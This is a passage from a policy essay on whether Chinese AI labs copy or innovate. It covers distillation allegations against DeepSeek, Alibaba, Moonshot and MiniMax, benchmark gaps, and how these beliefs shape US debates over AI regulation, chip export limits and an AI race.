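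The institute's comments are more informative than its scores. Li Xiuquan, who directs one of its research centres, named original basic innovation and high-performance computing as Chinese weaknesses, and said that China still had fewer highly cited papers at the top AI conferences. A state institute has little reason to criticize its own country's research, although one that advises on science policy may want more money for basic work. Liang Wenfeng and Mu-ming Poo made a similar assessment when they spoke about going "from 0 to 1". All three described a shortage of original work, which is a much weaker claim than saying there is none.

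### The distillation allegations

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, is the more direct evidence for copying. In February 2026 Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude on an industrial scale, in breach of its terms. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) also calls distillation a legitimate method that labs commonly use to make smaller versions of their own models. AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) describes a June letter, seen by Reuters, in which Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a larger campaign.

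*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by SCSP, an American think tank that studies technological competition, collects Anthropic's counts of exchanges. An exchange is one request to Claude and its response.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude |
| --- | --- |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | over 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 |

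SCSP cautions that these allegations come from one company and cover different periods, and that nobody has independently verified them. Anthropic competes with all four firms. Its records put it in a good position to count exchanges, but they can't show what a firm did with the answers.

It is hard to say whether 28.8 million exchanges is a lot, because that depends on the stage of training. If the average response ran to 1,000 tokens, they would total about 29 billion tokens, or 0.2 percent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. In the later stages of training, though, a few thousand good examples can change how a model behaves, so even DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could matter. That low count doesn't exonerate DeepSeek either, since it covers only Claude. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a committee of Congress that DeepSeek employees had systematically harvested outputs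 from OpenAI's models too.

The accused firms have said little. Alibaba had not responded to the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* when it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article's rebuttal comes from Tian Feng, a former dean of the Intelligence Industry Research Institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a common way to compress models and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". He makes a fair defence of the technique but doesn't address whether Alibaba broke Anthropic's terms. DeepSeek had partly answered the older charge about OpenAI in its revised R1 paper. It acknowledged that V3's training data included text by OpenAI's models from web pages, but denied deliberately adding such text in the last phase of V3's main training.

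Better evidence comes from what Chinese researchers have published themselves. In November 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries its findings. Three of the papers show what distillation involves in practice:

- In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further.
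- In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the responses before training smaller Qwen models on them.
- In February 2026, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan described having GPT-4o write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems, and training a smaller model to produce such plans.

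A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to teams short of computing power because they can pay once for an American model's answer to a hard question, then train on that answer as often as they like.

The Reuters review leaves little doubt that distillation from American models is now routine in Chinese industry. It can't show how much distillation contributed to the strongest Chinese models, because the examples mostly concern small models or single skills, and Reuters chose documents that dealt with the subject. China produced about 45,000 AI papers in 2024, according to Stanford HAI.

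The Shanghai Jiao Tong team that used o1's answers had just shown how well distillation works, but it warned that relying too much on the method could stifle original innovation and leave developers waiting for breakthroughs by whoever had the stronger model. Liang had complained of the same habit of waiting.

### Why the gap narrowed

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have closed in on American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously. Washington was pressing China on the issue at the time, and people close to Chinese developers would prefer to credit the engineering.

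The gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed since 2023. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score. SCSP estimated from a chart that the American lead was 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and 9 in November 2025. A later comparison in SCSP's October 2026 report lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 158.

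Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, shows a similar pattern. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that R1 briefly matched the top American model in February 2025, and that the best American model led by 2.7 percent in March 2026. That percentage means little, because the ratings' zero point is arbitrary. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) gives the ratings as 1,503 and 1,464. On the usual scale, a 39-point difference means voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time.

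On these measures, China was still behind in 2026, though not by much. But a benchmark score combines the effects of everything a developer did. A lab that designed a better training method and a lab that trained on Claude's answers could both gain ten points, and most Chinese labs have probably done some of each. SCSP makes the same point in its report and grants that Chinese engineers have made real gains.

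Most of the narrowing happened long before Alibaba's campaign, which Anthropic places between April 22 and June 5, 2026, so that campaign can't have caused it. Earlier distillation could still have contributed, since the Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers were already using o1's answers in 2024.

The cleanest test would be to train the same model twice with equal computing power, once with outputs from American models in the data and once with those outputs replaced by other material. Only the developers could do this at full scale, and they have no reason to publish the result. Comparing R1-Zero with R1 comes close for one skill, since R1-Zero did nearly as well in competition mathematics without the worked examples used to train R1. The comparison is imperfect because the base model's data already included some text from OpenAI's models.

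Outsiders could also compare firms. If distillation were the main cause, the firms that used it most should have gained the most, after allowing for their size and computing power. Moonshot made the Chinese model in SCSP's latest comparison, yet Anthropic attributes over eight times as many exchanges to Alibaba as to Moonshot. This is very weak evidence against distillation as the main cause, because it covers only four firms and there is no count of what each took from OpenAI or Google.

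Comparing skills might work better. SCSP lists software engineering and agents' reasoning among the targets of the alleged Alibaba campaign, so if distillation worked, Chinese models should have caught up fastest in those skills. The Chinese state institute reported in July 2026 that the United States still led in coding, agents and mathematical reasoning, while China did especially well in generating video. But firms would also target their weakest skills, so a remaining American lead doesn't show that distillation failed. Researchers would need scores for each skill from before and after a campaign, and ideally from a period when an American company had cut off access.

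Just Security argues that China's efficiency gains did not rest on engineering alone. This is plausible for the cost of training, because a model that learns from good answers may need less computation to reach a given level. It can't be true of the memory savings, because V3's cache is small due to how DeepSeek designed its attention and would be the same size whatever text the model had trained on. Claude's answers also don't describe how Anthropic built Claude, so a lab can copy a model's behaviour through distillation and still have to invent the methods or read about them.

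### American products built on Chinese models

American developers borrow from China too, mostly by starting from open-weight models. Liu Yin reports the Chinese institute's finding that Chinese models have overtaken American ones both in downloads and in the number of new models that people derive from them. Several of the borrowers are well known:

- Perplexity, an AI search company, released R1 1776 in February 2025. It is DeepSeek's R1 with further training to make it answer questions that the Chinese government censors.
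- Nvidia released its OpenReasoning-Nemotron models in July 2025. It started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and trained on solutions that R1 had written, which is distillation from a Chinese model by the world's leading maker of AI chips.
- Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company's customer-service agent relied heavily on Qwen.
- Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, acknowledged in March 2026 that it had built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

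These companies had permission. DeepSeek's licence for R1 explicitly allows others to distil it, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors. Permission matters greatly in judging the firms' conduct, but it does not show where the ideas came from. If training on o1's answers makes Alibaba an imitator, then training on R1's answers makes Nvidia one, and few people would describe Nvidia that way. The popularity of Qwen or Kimi does not prove that they are original either, since a developer may choose a base model because it is good and free. Moonshot is also one of the firms Anthropic accuses, so part of what Cursor took from Kimi may have come from Claude.

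## How the belief is used in arguments about an AI race

Many American politicians and executives describe AI as an arms race, in which the United States and China compete for a decisive capability and whoever slows down loses. Some people have used the belief that China only copies to argue that the United States could regulate AI without losing the race, and others to argue that it should cut China off from American chips and models. When R1 seemed to refute the belief, people took that as a reason to race faster.

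### Regulating from a safe lead

In 2023 Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding published "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess" in the magazine *Foreign Affairs*. CSET, where Toner worked, summarises it as an answer to people who feared that regulation would let China overtake the United States. The argument runs as follows:

1. Chinese language models trail American ones by years and depend heavily on American research and technology.
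2. A developer that depends on the leader's research slows down when the leader does.
3. China would therefore not overtake the United States even if regulation slowed American companies.

Toner, Xiao and Ding compared Chinese labs to a slower cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream. Chinese researchers had told them that the lag was at least two or three years. They had also found 17 Chinese models built with Nvidia's chips and only three built with Chinese ones. In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, an interview from the same year, Ding added that the best Chinese labs had revenue targets to meet, so they funded an approach only after someone else had shown that it worked.

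Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had given the opposite warning at a Senate hearing that May. He said that regulation might slow American industry so much "that China or somebody else makes faster progress" (transcript in Hendrix, 2023).

Whether Altman's fear is reasonable depends on how much Chinese labs rely on copying American ones. Suppose China is two years behind and regulation halves the American pace. A lab that only copies is always where the leader was two years earlier, so the gap in ability would shrink by half over the next two years and then stay constant. A lab that could keep up the old pace on its own would catch up after four years and then pull ahead. If it started only six months behind, it would catch up after one year.

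A lab that only copies can't overtake the labs it copies, but DeepSeek worked out much of R1's method for itself. By its own estimate, its V4 model is only three to six months behind the best models. The claim that Chinese labs are years behind is out of date, and it is now doubtful that they would slow down much if American labs did. They might slow down somewhat, since R1 came after OpenAI had shown that reasoning models were worth building, and nobody knows whether a Chinese lab would have taken that risk first.

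Another argument for regulation doesn't depend on the belief. Toner, Xiao and Ding had listed China's strict AI rules among the country's handicaps. Sheehan (2026) notes in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China* that Chinese AI companies took off after Beijing regulated AI. This is weak evidence that the rules did no harm, since the companies might have grown faster without them, but it is better evidence against the idea that a country that regulates AI must fall behind.

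### Cutting off chips and models

If Chinese labs advance by copying American models and using American chips, and the United States can withhold both, then doing so should preserve the American lead. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent making a short version of this argument in September 2026: "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." Taken literally, his statement also means the United States has no need to hurry. But according to Lawfare, the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 made dominance in the race its main goal and called for cutting "red tape" to achieve it.

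On April 22, 2026, a House committee advanced a bill that would create a public list of companies responsible for distillation and authorise sanctions against them, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes. The next day Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, accused entities based mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports his argument that abilities gained this way may not last, because methods of detecting and blocking distillation are improving.

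At talks in Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators that some distillation could amount to theft of intellectual property. According to AsiaOne, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitments. On September 8, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency published a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, among others, and described distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of their strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called the charges groundless and threatened countermeasures.

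The agencies inferred from the scale of distillation that it is central, but scale doesn't show how much of the companies' progress comes from it. Kyle Chan of Brookings told a House committee in April that distillation does not fully explain that progress. His testimony, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), points to original methods that Chinese labs have published and American researchers recognise.

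Even if most of the progress did come from copying, denial would hold back only the labs that are unable to invent. A lab that copies because it is easier can start inventing once copying gets harder. Denial can therefore secure a permanent lead only if China cannot innovate. That is the institutional argument of 2014, and it is much harder to defend than the claim that China copies. Liang Wenfeng described copying as a habit that companies had learned in easy times and would lose.

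Chip limits are easier to justify than Bessent's remark suggests, because labs that do original research need computing power too. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though not consistently. In December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful chip. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese companies' common practice of getting around the limits by renting American chips in other countries' data centres. The data centres must now identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The rule also requires new licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Its stated aim is to make it harder for companies based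 in "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

Distillation can undercut chip limits, as AsiaOne notes, because a lab that trains on an American model's answers gets some of the benefit of the computing power behind them. Chip limits are therefore less effective against a lab that copies than against one that works everything out for itself. This is a good reason to guard the models as well as the chips.

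Another reply is that scarcity makes Chinese labs more inventive. Chan says they turned to more efficient designs largely out of necessity, citing Moonshot's less demanding form of attention and Alibaba's work on storing parameters in four bits. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that the limits failed. When a Chinese lab publishes a method that doubles what a chip can do, American labs can use it on their own chips, and the ratio between the two sides' computing capacity stays the same.

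DeepSeek's success is also weaker evidence against the chip export limits than it first seemed. DeepSeek says it trained V3 on H800 chips, which were legal to sell to China until October 2023. Gregory Allen testified to Congress that Nvidia's disclosed sales to China in the preceding year exceeded $9 billion.

The growth of China's own chip industry is a more serious objection. Chinese chips made up nearly 41 percent of the Chinese market in 2025, according to Chan, whereas Nvidia had held 90 percent or more before 2023. Chan concludes that the limits have slowed Chinese AI for now but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the longer run. The market share isn't conclusive evidence of faster chipmaking, since a ban on the best foreign chips raises the domestic share even if domestic chips barely improve.

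### Surprise as a reason to race

On January 26, 2025, six days after DeepSeek released R1, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment" in a post that Fortune (2025) reproduced. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. A few days after Andreessen's post, Rampell (2025), a partner at his firm, recalled in *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People* that the shock of Sputnik set off a crash programme that put Americans on the moon by 1969. Trump called DeepSeek "a wake-up call" and told American industry to be "laser-focused on competing to win", according to Meyer (2025).

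The argument for a race is that Americans thought China could not match them, DeepSeek's R1 proved them wrong, and the United States must therefore speed up before China overtakes it. But how much R1 surprised people depended on what they had believed. Someone who thought China was three years behind and learned that it was a few months behind had good reason to change the estimate, but Chinese progress had not sped up that week. DeepSeek had published its main methods in the first half of 2024, so people who had read those papers had less reason to be surprised. Malik (2025), in *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*, wrote that the Sputnik analogy revealed more about "American neuroses" than about DeepSeek.

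Andreessen had reached the same conclusion before R1 existed. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes an earlier essay against AI safety regulation, in which he called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". The phrase "Sputnik moment" was also in use before R1. Ding recalled in 2023 that prominent people had applied it to China's 2017 national AI plan. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, so it stands to gain from light regulation, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. Transformer grants that some people who make it have legitimate concerns.

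Altman still cited China as the reason for caution about regulation after the estimated US lead had shrunk from years to months between an earlier hearing and one in May 2025. At the May 2025 hearing, Senator Ted Cruz asked how far ahead the United States was, and Altman answered "not a huge amount of time", according to Fortune (2025). Altman wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", as Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* records. If both a long lead and a short one count against slowing down, the argument depends little on the size of the lead.

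Farrell Gregory and Samuel Hammond raise the alarm more carefully in *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* (American Affairs, 2026). They write that people overstated DeepSeek's technical advances, but that the shock exposed American complacency, which they blame partly on "the persistent myth that Chinese companies can only copy but not innovate". They see the same mistake in the newer assumption that Chinese models will always be cheaper and slightly worse. They point out that China became a peer of the United States in manufacturing by selling good-enough products at very low prices.

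Gregory and Hammond's argument, unlike Andreessen's, holds even if R1 was nothing special. But the complacency they criticise is harder to find, at least in how Americans spent their money. Trump announced a privately funded $500 billion programme of AI data centres days before R1 alarmed investors, and Washington had been restricting chip exports to China for over two years when R1 appeared. The charge of complacency better fits the Americans they discuss next, who judge the contest only by frontier models and data centres and pay little attention to how widely each country uses AI.

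### Doubts about a single race

Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that the United States and China are on different paths and could each lead in different things, rather than competing in one race with one winner. American firms control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms around 10 percent, but Kahl thinks the two countries' best models already differ little for everyday work such as summarising documents or writing routine code. China may gain ground by spreading cheaper models abroad and building AI into machines and factories. Kahl calls the likely result an asymmetric bipolarity.

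A sevenfold advantage in computing power would matter enormously if both governments were mainly trying to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that outperforms human experts at nearly everything. Beijing's published plans stress applying AI instead. According to Gregory and Hammond, the AI Plus plan of August 2025 aims to integrate AI into 70 percent of six key areas by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, and mentions neither the United States nor competition. The five-year plan that China's legislature approved in March 2026 aims to "seize the commanding heights of AI industrial applications", although it also calls for breakthroughs in fundamental theory.

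Plans are easy to write, and a government that hoped to reach AGI first might not announce it, so its spending is better evidence of its goals. According to Gregory and Hammond, the city of Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, pays a company 1 million yuan for making a model open source and 5 million yuan for a product with uses in manufacturing or heavy industry. But the chief executives of Moonshot and Zhipu say openly that they are pursuing AGI. Gregory and Hammond conclude that the central government hasn't settled on one approach, and they see new signs that party officials take superintelligence seriously. They are more cautious than Chan, who told Congress that AGI is not the policymakers' goal.

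If the contest is about using AI, copying is not much of a weakness. Ding's example is the United States in the late nineteenth century, which invented relatively little but was very good at using European advances in its industries. The Soviet Union had many great scientists after 1945 but struggled to spread their advances through its economy. In 2023 Ding thought China was weaker at spreading technology than at inventing it, almost the reverse of the popular belief. About 400 American universities had at least one researcher who had published at a top AI conference, compared with about 100 in China. That count is a rough measure of how many ordinary AI engineers a country can train, and it predates the AI Plus plan.

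Not everyone accepts that there are several races. Johannes Späth of oiip, an Austrian institute for international affairs, wrote in July 2026 that AI is "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China. This could be true if the first country to build a far more capable system gained an advantage that the other could never undo. A Lowy Institute article argues the opposite, that Chinese labs would probably follow an American breakthrough closely, much as other countries followed the United States in building the atomic bomb. Here the belief that China is good at copying is a reason not to race at all, because coming first is worth little if China catches up a few months later.

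### Inventing, leading and deploying

Much of the confusion in these arguments comes from using evidence about who invents AI methods to decide what to do about who leads in AI or who deploys it. Who invents the methods matters mostly for what the United States can withhold. If Chinese labs depended on American ideas, secrecy and tighter control over models' outputs would slow them. To the extent that they produce their own ideas, American developers also lose when the exchange stops, as the Allen Institute would have if DeepSeek had kept GRPO to itself. The originality of a model's design does not affect how dangerous it is, so a model that can help someone break into a computer network is just as harmful if its makers borrowed every method in it.

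Who leads, and by how much, affects how long American companies can work on safety before a rival catches up. A two-month delay for testing shortens the lead by two months if the rival keeps its pace. That is a substantial loss from a lead of three to six months, but it would have been a small one in 2023. If the rival stays a fixed number of months behind, however, American labs can't lengthen their lead by moving faster. Doubling their pace would bring both countries to the most dangerous systems sooner. How much a shorter lead matters also depends on whether Späth is right that coming first is decisive, and evidence about who invented what can't settle that.

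A country's ability to deploy AI depends heavily on electricity, skilled workers and the price of a good model. Chip limits also matter, since running a model for millions of people takes many chips, but much of the useful policy is domestic. Chan recommends faster permits for power plants and grid connections, and perhaps financial incentives for American labs to release more open-weight models, because developers from Japan to Africa are building on Alibaba's and DeepSeek's. Chan says those developers want strong performance at little or no cost, which they can get from a Chinese model regardless of who invented its methods.
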